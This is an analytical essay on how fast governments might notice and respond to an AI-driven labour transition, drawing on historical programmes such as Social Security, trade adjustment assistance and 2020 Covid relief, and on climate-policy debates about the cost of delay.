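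A fund can last while the payments from it shrink, as happened in Alaska. The state's constitution protects the capital of its oil fund, but not the yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, to about $1,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. The cut left the fund intact, so a later legislature could raise the dividend again. A basic income paid from ordinary taxes would have no such reserve.

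Governments have taken personal holdings too. Argentina took over its citizens' private pension accounts in 2008, and Hungary pressed nearly all of its savers to hand theirs to the state in 2010 and 2011. Both countries were democracies whose governments were short of money. A government that lost its wage tax revenue during a transition would be in a similar position.

Citizens can also give up their shares voluntarily. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group owned much of Russian industry. Growiec and colleagues therefore say that citizens should not be able to sell their holdings or accumulate more of them. But a special class of shares that nobody can sell would be easier for a government to single out. If citizens held ordinary shares, the same laws would protect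 them and the billionaires, and a government could hardly attack one group without alarming the other.

Ownership also gives less control than it seems to. One citizen among 300 million has almost no influence over a company's managers, and most small shareholders don't vote. A public fund can vote as a single large shareholder, but citizens have to trust the politicians who run it. The shares may also be in the wrong companies. Britain's landowners held most of the country's capital when industrialisation began, but much of the new wealth came from factories and railways that other people owned.

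Trammell and Ho also consider an extreme version of ownership, in which each citizen gets a device that can shut down some valuable machines. This would restore something like the power to strike. They admit that the idea might sound cartoonish and would be extremely dangerous for critical infrastructure if done badly. Still, no other option on their list would give people something to withhold if courts and elections stopped protecting them.

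All the other options depend on those institutions, so protecting them is also a form of preparation. Bell and Korinek, in *AI's Economic Peril*, hope that a stronger democracy would reduce inequality, which would strengthen democracy further. Carvalho suggests choosing some legislators by lot. They would owe nothing to campaign donors, but they would start with little experience, and lobbyists could still try to win them over. A country could test this in a local council long before any transition and drop it if it worked badly.

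## How quickly governments notice and respond

Even a government that wants to help needs time to notice the transition, decide what to do, build the means of doing it, and wait for the policy to take effect. The last two steps make up the policy's lead time. With a basic income, for example, officials might see pay falling in one year's statistics, argue over a law for most of the next, and then spend months compiling a register before anyone received money. A total delay of three years would use up a small part of a twenty-year transition, more than half of a five-year one, and all of a two-year one.

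### What would show first

Firms that need fewer people usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, because dismissals cost money and upset the staff who remain. So the first sign of a transition would probably be young people who cannot find a first job. American statistics measure this poorly. The fastest official figure is the weekly count of new claims for unemployment benefit, which comes out five days after the week ends, but a graduate who has never worked usually cannot claim. Data on pay by occupation would show whether AI was undercutting bookkeepers or lawyers, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines three years of surveys to produce them and publishes the result about a year later.

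The monthly job figures come out faster but need correcting. In September 2025 the Bureau estimated that employers had 911,000 fewer jobs in March of that year than it had reported. A few weeks later a government shutdown stopped the Bureau's household survey, and October 2025 became the first month since 1948 without an official unemployment rate.

None of these figures shows a cause. New York now requires employers to disclose when AI automation leads to a mass layoff, which OnLabor's *How trade displacement history can prepare for AI displacement now* calls the first state measure of its kind. Employers have little reason to volunteer this information, and none did in the first months after the state added the disclosure question in March 2025.

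A recession could also make the start of a labor transition look like an ordinary downturn. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites research that up to 90% of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession. Officials would cut interest rates and extend benefits for a few months, and might need another year or two to see that the jobs were not coming back.

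### Whether pay or jobs would move first

A worked example by Imas's team at Google DeepMind shows why wages might fall before employment does. Six coders, six writers and two coordinators form two firms of seven. Each coder or writer earns 4.15, where 1 is the cost of running one copy of an AI agent. Employers pay this much because skilled people are scarce. In the example, an early AGI that is better than the average person but not better than the best specialists makes those skills less scarce. The coders' and writers' pay falls about 30%, to 2.90, but they all keep working because anyone who stays out of production gets only 0.25.

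Wages in the model can fall freely, but real employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff, so a drop in demand for a skill may appear first as fewer vacancies. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025), the best-known study of AI and jobs, found this pattern in records from the American payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew by 6–9%. Pay hardly changed. After allowing for firm-wide changes, the study found that employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to that of young workers in the least exposed ones. A revision in November 2025 raised this figure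 to 16%.

Other researchers found no such effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and matched their answers to official records. They found that chatbots had changed neither earnings nor hours in any of 11 exposed occupations, and they could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Their surveys ended in 2024, before firms made much use of AI agents. The Yale Budget Lab reported in October 2025 that the American mix of occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had after the arrival of the internet, and that this change had begun before ChatGPT. Smith wrote on Noahpinion that employment had barely changed, and in July 2026 this was true of Americans aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54, and of young graduates. He also cited a study in which companies that adopted AI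 hired more people than others in their industry.

The steep rise in interest rates in 2022 and the end of a hiring spree at technology firms could also explain what happened to young programmers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors got similar results when they left technology firms out, which weakens this explanation but does not quite rule it out.

The payroll study and the national figures can both be right. If two million young people had worked in highly exposed occupations, a fall of 16% would mean 320,000 fewer jobs, which is 0.2% of American payroll employment and easy to miss in a national survey. On this evidence, AI may have hurt a small group of workers, and no transition had begun by late 2026. A finance ministry should still worry that, four years after ChatGPT appeared, economists with excellent data disagree about whether it has put young programmers out of work.

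The early months of very different futures could look alike. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths from 2026 to 2030. On the modest path, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points, and the official survey cannot reliably detect a monthly change smaller than about 0.2 points. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, the labour share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. These effects would be obvious in 2030, but a government would have to recognise the path in 2027 or 2028 to have help in place by then. The typical American adult in the paper's own survey expects something in between, with output 8% higher and cognitive employment 4% lower by 2030.

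### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus tried to solve this problem with long-run statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked what the data should look like if computers were becoming good enough substitutes for everything else in production. Productivity growth would speed up. Capital would take a rising share of income, and computers and software would make up a rising share of capital. Wages would grow faster and faster, because workers would have ever more capital to work with.

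Nordhaus ran seven tests for an approaching Singularity on American data, and five failed. The tests on capital's share of income and on the weight of information equipment passed, but both trends were so slow that they put the Singularity around the end of the century or later. He concluded that it was not near.

Both trends have since continued. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. (This measure leaves out the self-employed, so it is lower than the 60% that Korinek and Jones start from.) Heavy spending on data centres is adding to the stock of information equipment. Productivity growth still doesn't meet the test. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in nonfarm businesses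 grew 2.1% from a year earlier, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years.

The fall in labour's share is weak evidence of a Singularity, because the share has been drifting down since about 1970 and AI can explain little of that. The tests also look for trends over decades, so they suit a gradual approach better than a sudden one. A transition of two or five years could be half over before it changed those trends. The wage test might even mislead, because Nordhaus expected wage growth to accelerate on the way to a Singularity, whereas in Korinek and Suh's model wages rise and then collapse.

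### Social Security: ten years from the crash to the first pension

The time between noticing a problem and paying people varies greatly. After the stock market crash of October 1929, American unemployment rose from about 3% to about 25% in 1933. The problem was easy to notice, but deciding how to respond took longer. President Herbert Hoover relied mainly on charities and local governments. Congress passed the Social Security Act in August 1935, after Franklin Roosevelt had replaced Hoover and a committee had spent about six months designing it.

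Building the pension system took more than four years. Officials began collecting a payroll tax in January 1937 and had issued some 35 million Social Security numbers by the end of that year. Monthly pensions began in January 1940. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Congress wanted workers to pay in before they collected benefits. The system left out farm and domestic workers, who were among the poorest.

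The same government moved much faster with a simpler programme. Roosevelt created the Civil Works Administration in November 1933, and by January it employed about four million people on roads, schools and parks. It could start quickly because it needed no contribution records and took over staff and projects from existing agencies. Unlike Social Security, which still pays pensions, it closed within months.

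### Trade assistance: an early law that arrived late

Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports, shows that passing a law early is not always enough. Leibenluft (2026) traces its history in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*. The president of the steelworkers' union proposed it in 1954 to a government commission, which rejected it 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy supported the idea as a senator and made it law as president in 1962. The programme was generous on paper. Together with unemployment insurance, it could replace up to 75% of a worker's wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks during training.

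Workers had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss. Congress had tightened this condition during negotiations, and the tariff commission interpreted it even more strictly. In about the first six years, the commission received 26 applications and approved none. It certified the first petitions in November 1969, 15 years after the original proposal.

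In 1974 Congress loosened the rules and required a decision within 60 days. The programme then certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. After a surge of nearly 700,000 approvals in 1980, the Reagan administration and Congress cut the programme back, and the approval rate dropped from 81% to below 15%. So few people applied afterwards that one expert thought many workers believed the programme had ended.

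It was nearly forty years old and in poor shape when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *‘The gains will be substantial’* (Rogelberg, 2026) treats that event as the start of the "China shock". Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* puts the loss at 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs over seven years, which is modest for the whole country but devastating for the towns that made furniture or clothing. Workers there found new jobs far more slowly than economists had expected. Economists were also slow to see the damage, and the study that changed most of their minds, *The China Syndrome* by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, appeared in 2013.

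Congress widened the programme in 2002, adding a tax credit for health insurance and covering makers of components. It did not include service workers until 2009, when it also provided training support for up to two and a half years and wage insurance for workers over 50. The programme certified about 280,000 people in the 2010 fiscal year, the most since 1980, and lapsed in 2022 when Congress failed to renew it.

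Workers who did get help may have gained more than earlier studies suggested. Leibenluft reports that recent studies are more favourable to the programme, and AI Frontiers cites an estimate that its wage insurance raised the chance of being in work by 8–17% and largely paid for itself. The main failure was that the programme reached too few workers, too slowly. Leibenluft wants future schemes to avoid complicated approvals, and AI makes this advice more important because its role in a job loss can be harder to prove than that of imports. A factory worker could point to imports of the same kind of chair she made, but an accountant whose firm bought software, lost a client and froze hiring in the same year would struggle to prove which of these led to her losing her job.

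For now, the AI shock "is merely a potential shock", according to EIG's *AI versus the China Shock*. Rogelberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, also compares AI with the China shock and is encouraged because he expects large overall gains. The China shock studies and Slok could both be right, since a country can gain from trade while some towns do not recover.

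### 2020: money in a month, and broken benefit offices

President Trump declared a national emergency over Covid-19 on March 13, 2020. Two weeks later he signed the CARES Act, a relief law worth about $2 trillion that the Senate had passed 96 to 0. The first payments, of up to $1,200 per adult, reached bank accounts in mid-April, and by early June the tax authority had sent 159 million payments worth $267 billion. The Census Bureau later calculated that stimulus payments kept 11.7 million people out of poverty that year.

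The tax authority could quickly pay people who had received tax refunds because it already had their bank details. It had more trouble paying people who earned too little to have to file a tax return. In September it was still writing to about nine million people who might not have claimed their money.

Unemployment benefits went much worse. Each state runs its own system, and some relied on software written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959. New Jersey's governor publicly appealed for volunteers who knew it. Congress wanted to replace a set proportion of each worker's wage, but many state computers could not do the calculation, so it added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefits. *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra, 2020) estimated that about three quarters of eligible workers could receive more in benefits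 than they had earned. Some people waited weeks or months for their first payment. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud accounted for $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11–15% of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic.

AI Frontiers likewise attributes delays in relief in other countries to poor labour-market data, clumsy benefit systems and missing payment networks, which more money could not fix quickly.

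It may be hard to decide as quickly again as Congress did in 2020. Everybody knew what had caused the layoffs, and most politicians expected them to be temporary. The first round of cash also cost only about a twentieth of what a poverty-line basic income would cost each year. Even so, agreement did not last, and after the extra $600 ran out at the end of July, Congress took until late December to pass another relief law.

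### Delays compared with transitions

The table shows how much of a transition would be over by the time help arrived, if a government responded at the same speed as in the past. The second row assumes that it pays as fast as it did in 2020 but takes a year to recognise what is happening.

| Response | Total delay | Two-year transition | Five-year transition | Twenty-year transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
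| Cash payments in 2020 | 1 month | 4% | 2% | under 1% |
| The same, after a year of uncertainty | 13 months | 54% | 22% | 5% |
| Wider trade assistance, 2001–2009 | 7 years 2 months | all | all | 36% |
| Social Security pensions, 1929–1940 | 10 years 3 months | all | all | 51% |

Cash is the only one of these responses that could arrive during a two-year transition, and a slow start would waste more than half of that time. The training that Congress offered displaced workers in 2009 could last longer than the transition. AI Frontiers, citing the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, says that even ambitious schemes to give citizens a share of capital would need several decades to spread ownership widely.

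A five-year transition gives a government time to introduce a new tax or a simple benefit if it notices within about a year and agrees quickly. If it responded as slowly as governments did after 1929 or 2001, the transition would be over before help arrived. The recoverable share from the earlier worked example would then be high for lost income, which a government can partly repay, and low for evictions and broken careers.

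The China shock suggests that even twenty years may not be a comfortable amount of time for governments to respond. Governments moved fastest when the harm was sudden and had an obvious cause, and slowest when it spread over a decade and fell on particular towns. A slow transition gives officials more time to act but less reason to do so. If AI took over one occupation after another, each group of displaced workers might be too small to force a decision, as furniture workers were during the China shock.

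Delay also differs from step to step. In 2020 the decision came quickly and the weak point was building the response, a problem that better computers could have fixed beforehand. In the Depression the trouble was mostly in deciding, and better computers would not have changed Hoover's mind. For AI, noticing may take longest. A government that wants to respond faster therefore has to know which step is slowing it down.

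### A simulation of late taxes

Even if a late policy arrives, it may achieve less. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tests this for a wealth tax. It simulates 2,000 households as the share of tasks done by machines rises from about half to about 95%. Households that persistently earn higher returns on their wealth pull ahead of the rest. Wossnig introduces the same tax at later and later dates and compares inequality at the end of each run. The later the tax starts, the more unequal the final distribution is, and the added inequality grows more than in proportion to the delay.

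Compounding explains this result. In the model, a household's return typically differs from the average by about five percentage points. If a household stayed that far ahead, its wealth relative to the average would be 28% higher after five years, 63% higher after ten and 165% higher after twenty. Delaying a tax from the fifth year to the twentieth therefore quadruples the wait but makes the gap nearly six times as large. Wossnig also finds that deeper automation makes wealth concentrate faster, which shortens the period in which a modest tax would be enough. He concludes that a credible tax introduced early works better than a larger one introduced late.

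There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this result. Wossnig gives no figures for the penalty for starting late, and warns that two of the three charts in that part of the paper come from earlier runs and only illustrate the mechanism. Each run lasts 600 periods, or six centuries, since the rates of return and depreciation are annual. The result is therefore weak evidence about a delay of two or five years. A later tax also has less time to work because the end date is fixed. In the current version of the model, new households with little wealth replace 2% of the population each period, or about 87% within a hundred periods, so some of the penalty would probably fade if the runs were longer.

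The tax in the model may work better than a real one would. The model allows for people hiding wealth or moving it abroad, but it also lets households hand shares to the state at book value without the share price falling. Under these assumptions, a 1% tax cuts the Gini coefficient for wealth (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) from about 0.63 to 0.19, a far larger drop than any actual wealth tax has produced.

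More importantly, automation always arrives in these runs, so the model cannot count the cost of introducing a tax early for a transition that never comes. It also measures wealth inequality, while a family that has lost its wages may care more about next month's rent. Still, the basic mechanism is sound, because a fortune becomes harder to redistribute as it compounds.

### What players in RAND's games found missing

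RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the government, held 26 tabletop games between April 2025 and May 2026 on scenarios in which AGI sets off an economic crisis. The players came from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, they warned that AGI could push whole categories of workers out of their jobs and overwhelm the existing safety net. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026), which draws on these games, concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

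Players also wanted capabilities and "playbooks", or plans for who does what, for a time when the economy, public trust and technical control over AI might all be failing at once. This fits what happened in 2020, when Congress approved the money within two weeks but the states lacked the systems to distribute it.

Girven, one of Sytsma's co-authors, says the games are meant to improve preparedness and that RAND does not offer them as predictions. The organisers record what players decide and where they hesitate, which helps identify gaps. But the scenarios assume a severe crisis, so it is not surprising that players found today's programmes too small. The games also cannot establish that a proposed remedy would work.

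The games also leave out much of the process of noticing. Players learn from the scenario that AGI has arrived and that people are losing their jobs to it. Real officials would first have to agree that this was happening, while payroll records conflicted with household surveys and employers left the question about AI blank.

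## What climate policy shows about waiting

RAND's players faced an imagined crisis, but for about forty years governments have had a real choice between paying early for protection against climate change and waiting for clearer evidence. Economists in that debate mostly disagreed about whether to make large cuts in emissions from the start or to begin with small cuts and increase them later, and few wanted to do nothing.

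### The case for a slow start

William Nordhaus, who tested American data for signs of a Singularity, also built the model that shaped this debate, DICE (the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model), which dates from 1992. In DICE, production releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and the warming reduces later production. A planner chooses how much to spend on cutting emissions. The best policy in the model is a carbon price that starts low and rises for decades. In *A Question of Balance* (2008), Nordhaus put that price at about $7 a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2005 and about $55 in 2100.

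A slow start is cheaper in DICE because later generations are richer, clean technology improves, and money not yet spent on cutting emissions earns a return elsewhere. In 1996 Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds published a related argument in *Nature*. They assumed a fixed ceiling on the concentration of carbon dioxide and looked for a cheap way to stay under it. Emissions could keep rising as usual for some years and then fall steeply, so that owners could replace power stations when they wore out instead of scrapping them early. Oceans and forests would also have longer to absorb the early emissions. Wigley and his co-authors warned against taking this as support for wait-and-see, because the steep cuts would need new technology, which had to be developed first.

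### The case for early cuts

In 2006 Nicholas Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government. He estimated that unchecked warming would be equivalent to losing at least 5%, and perhaps 20%, of world output every year, while preventing the worst of it would cost about 1%.

Much of the gap between Stern and Nordhaus came from how they valued the future. At a discount rate of 4% a year, close to the average in Nordhaus's model, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $20 today. At 1.4%, close to Stern's rate, it counts as about $250. When Nordhaus put Stern's assumptions about the future into DICE, the best carbon price for 2015 rose about tenfold. Better climate science could not settle the choice of discount rate, because that choice depends partly on what people owe their descendants.

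Martin Weitzman of Harvard thought Stern might be right for the wrong reason. He cared less about the likely damage than about the small chance of a catastrophe. In 2009 he estimated from the available studies that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air had a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 7°C, and a 1% chance of warming it by more than 10°C. If the odds of disaster fall more slowly than its severity rises, the expected loss has no upper limit, and the average outcome is a poor guide to policy. Nordhaus replied that this result holds only under special assumptions.

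Later economists built the insurance argument into their models. In standard models, one number measures both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike unequal consumption over time. Raising it makes people more afraid of disasters but also less willing to give up consumption for richer descendants, so the carbon price can fall. *Declining CO2 price paths* (Daniel, Litterman and Wagner, 2019) uses separate numbers for the two, as financial economists do to explain why shares earn more than bonds. In its model, a planner decides how much to cut emissions at a few dates between 2015 and 2300, and learns a little more each time about how fragile the climate is. The best carbon price starts high, usually rises briefly, and then declines because the uncertainty shrinks and clean technology gets cheaper.

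They also calculated the cost of delay in this model. They ruled out any cuts in the first period and asked how much extra consumption people would need in those years to be as well off as if policy had started on time. The totals in the table come from a slide presentation by Daniel and colleagues.

| Length of delay | Loss during the delay, as a share of consumption | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
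| 5 years | 11% a year | about $24 trillion |
| 10 years | 23% a year | about $100 trillion |
| 15 years | 36% a year | about $230 trillion |

Tripling the delay makes the total loss almost ten times as large, because the yearly loss grows and people bear it for longer. The figures depend heavily on the assumption that catastrophe becomes likely at around 6°C of warming. Daniel and colleagues concede that this choice is at best too cautious and "at worst arbitrary".

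*The welfare cost of delayed climate policy*, a newer paper by Daniel, Litterman and colleagues, gives a much lower estimate: a ten-year delay costs about 4% of consumption a year, or $3.6 trillion. The best carbon price for 2025 in this version is about $190 a tonne, but a price of about $63 would achieve roughly half the ideal cuts and avoid about two thirds of the loss. The drop from 23% to 4% is a good reason not to rely on either figure. The result for partial action is more useful to a government that doubts it can do everything at once.

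Other work supports a strong start. *CO2 as a Risky Asset* (2024) concludes that the risk of high long-term damage justifies stringent near-term emissions cuts. *Alternative carbon price trajectories can avoid excessive carbon removal* criticises scenarios in which the carbon price rises exponentially, because they rely on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air late in the century. Starting with a higher price and raising it more slowly meets the same climate target at a similar cost, with less dependence on a technology that may not work at that scale.

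Setting a low carbon price today also means relying on later governments to raise it. *Simple Rules for Climate Policy and Integrated Assessment* considers governments that are impatient about the next few years but more patient about the distant future. Each plans a steep rise in the carbon price, but its successor sets a lower price than planned because it is impatient about its own next few years. Gradual tightening fails here even though no government changes its values or learns anything new.

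### Why carbon dioxide punishes delay

People emit about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Roughly 45% of it stays in the air, and land and oceans absorb the rest, according to *Stabilising CO2 concentration as a channel for global disaster risk mitigation*. Emissions are therefore almost twice what land and oceans absorb, so a small cut would slow the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide without stopping it.

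In *Timing Is Everything*, Goulder (2020) gives three reasons why delaying climate policy is harmful. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, some of the damage, such as rising seas and the loss of species, is irreversible, and the amount in the air is already close to dangerous levels. At the start of 2018, on a central estimate, another 580 billion tonnes of emissions would have been enough to bring warming to 1.5°C. At 42 billion tonnes a year, that would take about 14 years, and less than two years longer if countries kept the promises they made in Paris in 2015.

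If the world had started cutting emissions in a straight line to zero in 2018, it could have taken almost 28 years, until about 2045, and stayed within those 580 billion tonnes. If emissions had stayed level for five years first, the world would have had less than 18 years for the cuts, until about 2040. After ten years of waiting, it would have had less than eight, until about 2035. Each year of delay takes two years off the time available for the cuts, so emissions must reach zero a year earlier.

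Sulphur dioxide, another pollutant from power stations, leaves the air within days. A government that regulates it ten years late has allowed ten years of harm, but the air then clears quickly. The extra warming from a ten-year delay in regulating carbon dioxide remains after regulation begins.

Many people do not see the difference between stabilising emissions and stabilising the concentration of carbon dioxide. John Sterman of MIT and Linda Booth Sweeney showed 212 MIT graduate students a graph in which the concentration rose slowly and then levelled off, and asked them to sketch the emissions that would produce it. Most of the students had trained in science, engineering or mathematics, yet 84% drew physically impossible paths. In a typical sketch, emissions levelled off well above the rate at which nature removes carbon dioxide, so the concentration would have kept rising.

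Sterman thinks people match patterns, so if the carbon dioxide concentration levels off, they draw emissions that level off too. Someone who thinks this way will expect the problem to stop growing soon after emissions stop growing, which makes wait-and-see look safe. The experiments show that intelligent people can badly underestimate how long a late response takes to work. They do not prove that this mistake is why voters favour delay, since people may also dislike the cost or distrust the government.

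### How much delay learning can justify

Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, sets students an exercise on when it is worth waiting for better information. A planner does not know climate sensitivity, S, the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The planner cuts a share μ of emissions at a cost of θμ², so each further cut costs more than the last. The damage is αS(1 − μ), where α converts warming into money.

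A planner who acts now knows only the average value of S, written m. The best cut is μ = αm/(2θ), and the expected total cost is

αm − α²m²/(4θ)

A planner who waits can make larger cuts if S turns out high and smaller ones if it turns out low. If V is the variance that learning removes, the expected cost falls to

αm − α²(m² + V)/(4θ)

Waiting wins so far because it costs nothing. Now suppose delay raises the cost of cutting emissions from θ to θ + η. Waiting is then better only if (m² + V)/(θ + η) is larger than m²/θ, which simplifies to

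V/m² > η/θ

The left side measures how much the planner learns, and the right side is the proportional rise in cost. If the average sensitivity is 3°C and learning removes a variance of 0.5, the left side is 0.5/9, or about 5.6%, so waiting is a mistake if it raises the cost of the cuts by more than that. In Scheidegger's exercise, S is equally likely to be anywhere between 2°C and 5°C. Even a planner who could learn its exact value by waiting should accept a cost increase of no more than about 6.1%.

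These limits are low because every plausible value of S requires substantial cuts, so learning changes only how large the cuts should be. The same formula can give a much higher limit when people don't know whether the danger exists. Suppose S is 1 if a Singularity comes and 0 if it does not, and p is the probability that it comes. If the planner learns the truth by waiting, the left side becomes (1 − p)/p. At a probability of 10% this equals 9, so delay could make the policy ten times as expensive before acting early became the better choice, while at 50% delay could make it twice as expensive.

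However, this calculation assumes that the news arrives before the harm. Suppose instead that a late policy prevents only a fraction r of the harm that an equally large early one would. If the late policy costs no more, waiting for news about a Singularity with a 10% probability is better only if r is above about 0.32. The threshold was 0.55 in the earlier worked example, where the possible loss was much larger relative to the cost of the policy. For the climate, with an average of 3 and a variance of 0.5, r would have to be above 0.97. The case for acting early on climate is therefore strong even if a late response works almost as well, while the case for acting early on a Singularity depends much more on how well a late response would work.

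The value of waiting also depends on how fast we learn. Scheidegger reports that older studies estimated that learning about climate sensitivity would take decades or centuries. More recent work by Friedl and colleagues suggests that good policy would resolve most of the uncertainty in about ten years. In their model, the prospect of learning roughly halves the best carbon price if the true sensitivity is moderate, but hardly changes it if the sensitivity is very high. Scheidegger concludes that, with realistic numbers, irreversible damage usually outweighs the value of waiting.

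### What delay bought and what it cost

Sanderson and O'Neill (2020), in *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change*, used the DICE climate-economy model to calculate what might have happened if the world had started limiting emissions earlier. On the lowest-cost path from 1980 that kept warming below 2°C, emissions could still have grown by 6% a decade until 2020, but they actually grew by 24% a decade. Starting in 2020, they would have to fall by 30% a decade over the next twenty years, or by 45% a decade after five more years of delay. Yearly spending on limiting emissions would reach 3% of world output within five years of a 2020 start, compared with 50 years if the world had started in 1980.

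Yet the total cost of meeting the 2°C target, discounted to the present, rose by only 10–20% over those forty years, because the world saved money while it waited and discounting makes later costs look smaller. The cost of meeting the 1.5°C target doubled. In runs with no temperature target, where the planner weighs damage against cost, the planner usually spent little before 2020, even if policy could begin in 1980. Delay in these runs raised the likely damage in 2100 by about 15%.

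That result supports Nordhaus, but it comes from his model. The planner in DICE knows the future perfectly, and clean technology gets cheaper on a fixed schedule whether or not anyone buys it. Solar panels, by contrast, got cheaper as more were installed. Their inflation-adjusted price fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to about $0.40 in 2019, dropping by roughly a fifth each time the total installed doubled. In 2000 Germany began to guarantee owners of new panels about €0.50 per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, far more than the electricity was worth, and German customers paid the difference. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built large factories to meet the demand. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market accounted for about 60% of the fall in panel costs since 1980.

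A country that waited until 2020 could therefore buy solar panels for a small fraction of what early German buyers had paid, but only because Germany had bought early. If every country had waited for cheaper panels, prices would have fallen much more slowly. Early spending does not always lower prices. Nuclear reactors became more expensive in both France and the United States as those countries built more of them.

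Delay also gave scientists time to learn, though they learned slowly. In 1979 an American expert panel put climate sensitivity between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range in 2013. The likely range is now about 2.5–4°C. If each range has about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value, learning reduced the variance by about 1.7. By the formula above, waiting forty years would have been worthwhile only if it raised the cost of cuts by less than about 19%. This comparison is very rough, but the cost of the 2°C target rose by about that much, and the cost of the 1.5°C target rose by far more.

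Even that calculation makes waiting look better than it was, because the planner decides only once. A real government could have started in 1980 and adjusted its policy as the evidence came in. Scientists could have kept studying the climate while governments acted.

Some of the delay came from holding out for a better policy. Most economists prefer a carbon price to subsidies and regulations, but the US Congress has never passed one. Goulder argues that a less efficient policy can be cheaper overall if it has a much better chance of starting soon, because starting sooner avoids some of the cost of delay. Economists miss this advantage when they compare policies as if all of them would start at the same time.

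### Rubin's lesson from the experts' disagreement

In *Beneficial Precaution*, the law professor Edward Rubin (2020) draws on this history to argue that when some specialists predict a catastrophe and others dismiss it, lawmakers should choose measures that would soften the crisis if it came, and that would bring immediate benefits or do little harm if it did not. They should not try to decide which experts are right, because modern research is too specialised for them to judge. Specialists disagreed about climate change for about three decades, he writes, and in that time governments could have promoted renewable energy, mass transit and intelligent buildings. He recommends the same approach to the Singularity.

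Such measures can achieve a great deal. After the oil crisis of 1973, France built dozens of nuclear reactors to reduce its dependence on imported oil, and it now has some of the cleanest electricity in the rich world. Sanderson and O'Neill's figures also support Rubin's case. In 1980 the world needed only to slow the growth of emissions, and better buildings and public transport could have done part of that. After two decades of rapid growth, the same measures would have fallen much further short of what was needed.

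But useful measures are easier to identify in hindsight. In 1980, solar power was far too expensive for subsidising it to count as a minor cost, and the technology might have failed. Rubin's rule would have allowed research and small trials, but probably not a subsidy as generous as Germany's, which proved to be one of the most valuable climate policies.

Broad agreement among experts did not lead to action either. Sanderson and O'Neill note that there was arguably a global consensus on the need for emissions cuts by the early 1990s. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but yearly emissions from fossil fuels have since grown by more than 60%. A government that promises to act on AI once the economists agree should explain why it would do better.

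### How far the comparison holds

There are two ways to compare AI with climate policy. The first likens automation to pollution, so the question is how soon to protect people from it. The second, which Bauer and Wagner use in *The AI Revolution Mirrors the Green Transition*, likens AI to clean energy. AI and clean energy both need trillions of dollars of investment before most of the benefits arrive, and both will displace workers, though the green transition threatens mainly blue-collar jobs and AI mainly office jobs. Bauer and Wagner think both changes are almost inevitable, and that governments should therefore guide them, retrain workers and share the gains instead of trying to stop them.

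Slowing AI down postpones its benefits if AI is like clean energy, but limits its harm if AI is like pollution. AI could be both, so the climate record is a better guide to when to protect workers than to how fast companies should build AI. The table compares climate change with a Singularity on that basis.

| | Climate change | Singularity | What the difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Carbon dioxide builds up for centuries | Lost pay stops when support starts, but fortunes keep growing | Waiting on cash support, acting early on ownership |
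| Speed | Decades to centuries | Perhaps two to twenty years | Acting early |
| Warning | A measured trend and a well-tested theory | Conflicting data and no agreed theory | Waiting on expensive policies, preparing for a late alarm |
| Reversibility | Seas and lost species do not recover | Money can replace income, but not lost careers or political power | Waiting on cash support, protecting institutions early |
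| Who gains from delay | Fossil fuel companies and today's consumers, at the expense of later generations | Owners of AI and today's taxpayers, at the expense of workers now alive | Waiting, if those workers can still vote and bargain |
| International agreement | Essential, since every country's emissions warm the whole planet | Needed for a slowdown, but not for support at home | Acting early at home |
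| Wealth of later generations | Probably several times richer | Possibly far richer, but not in the first years | Waiting on policies whose main cost is money |
| Early action makes later action cheaper | Yes, for solar panels | Yes, for payment systems, but hardly for the payments themselves | Building early, paying later |

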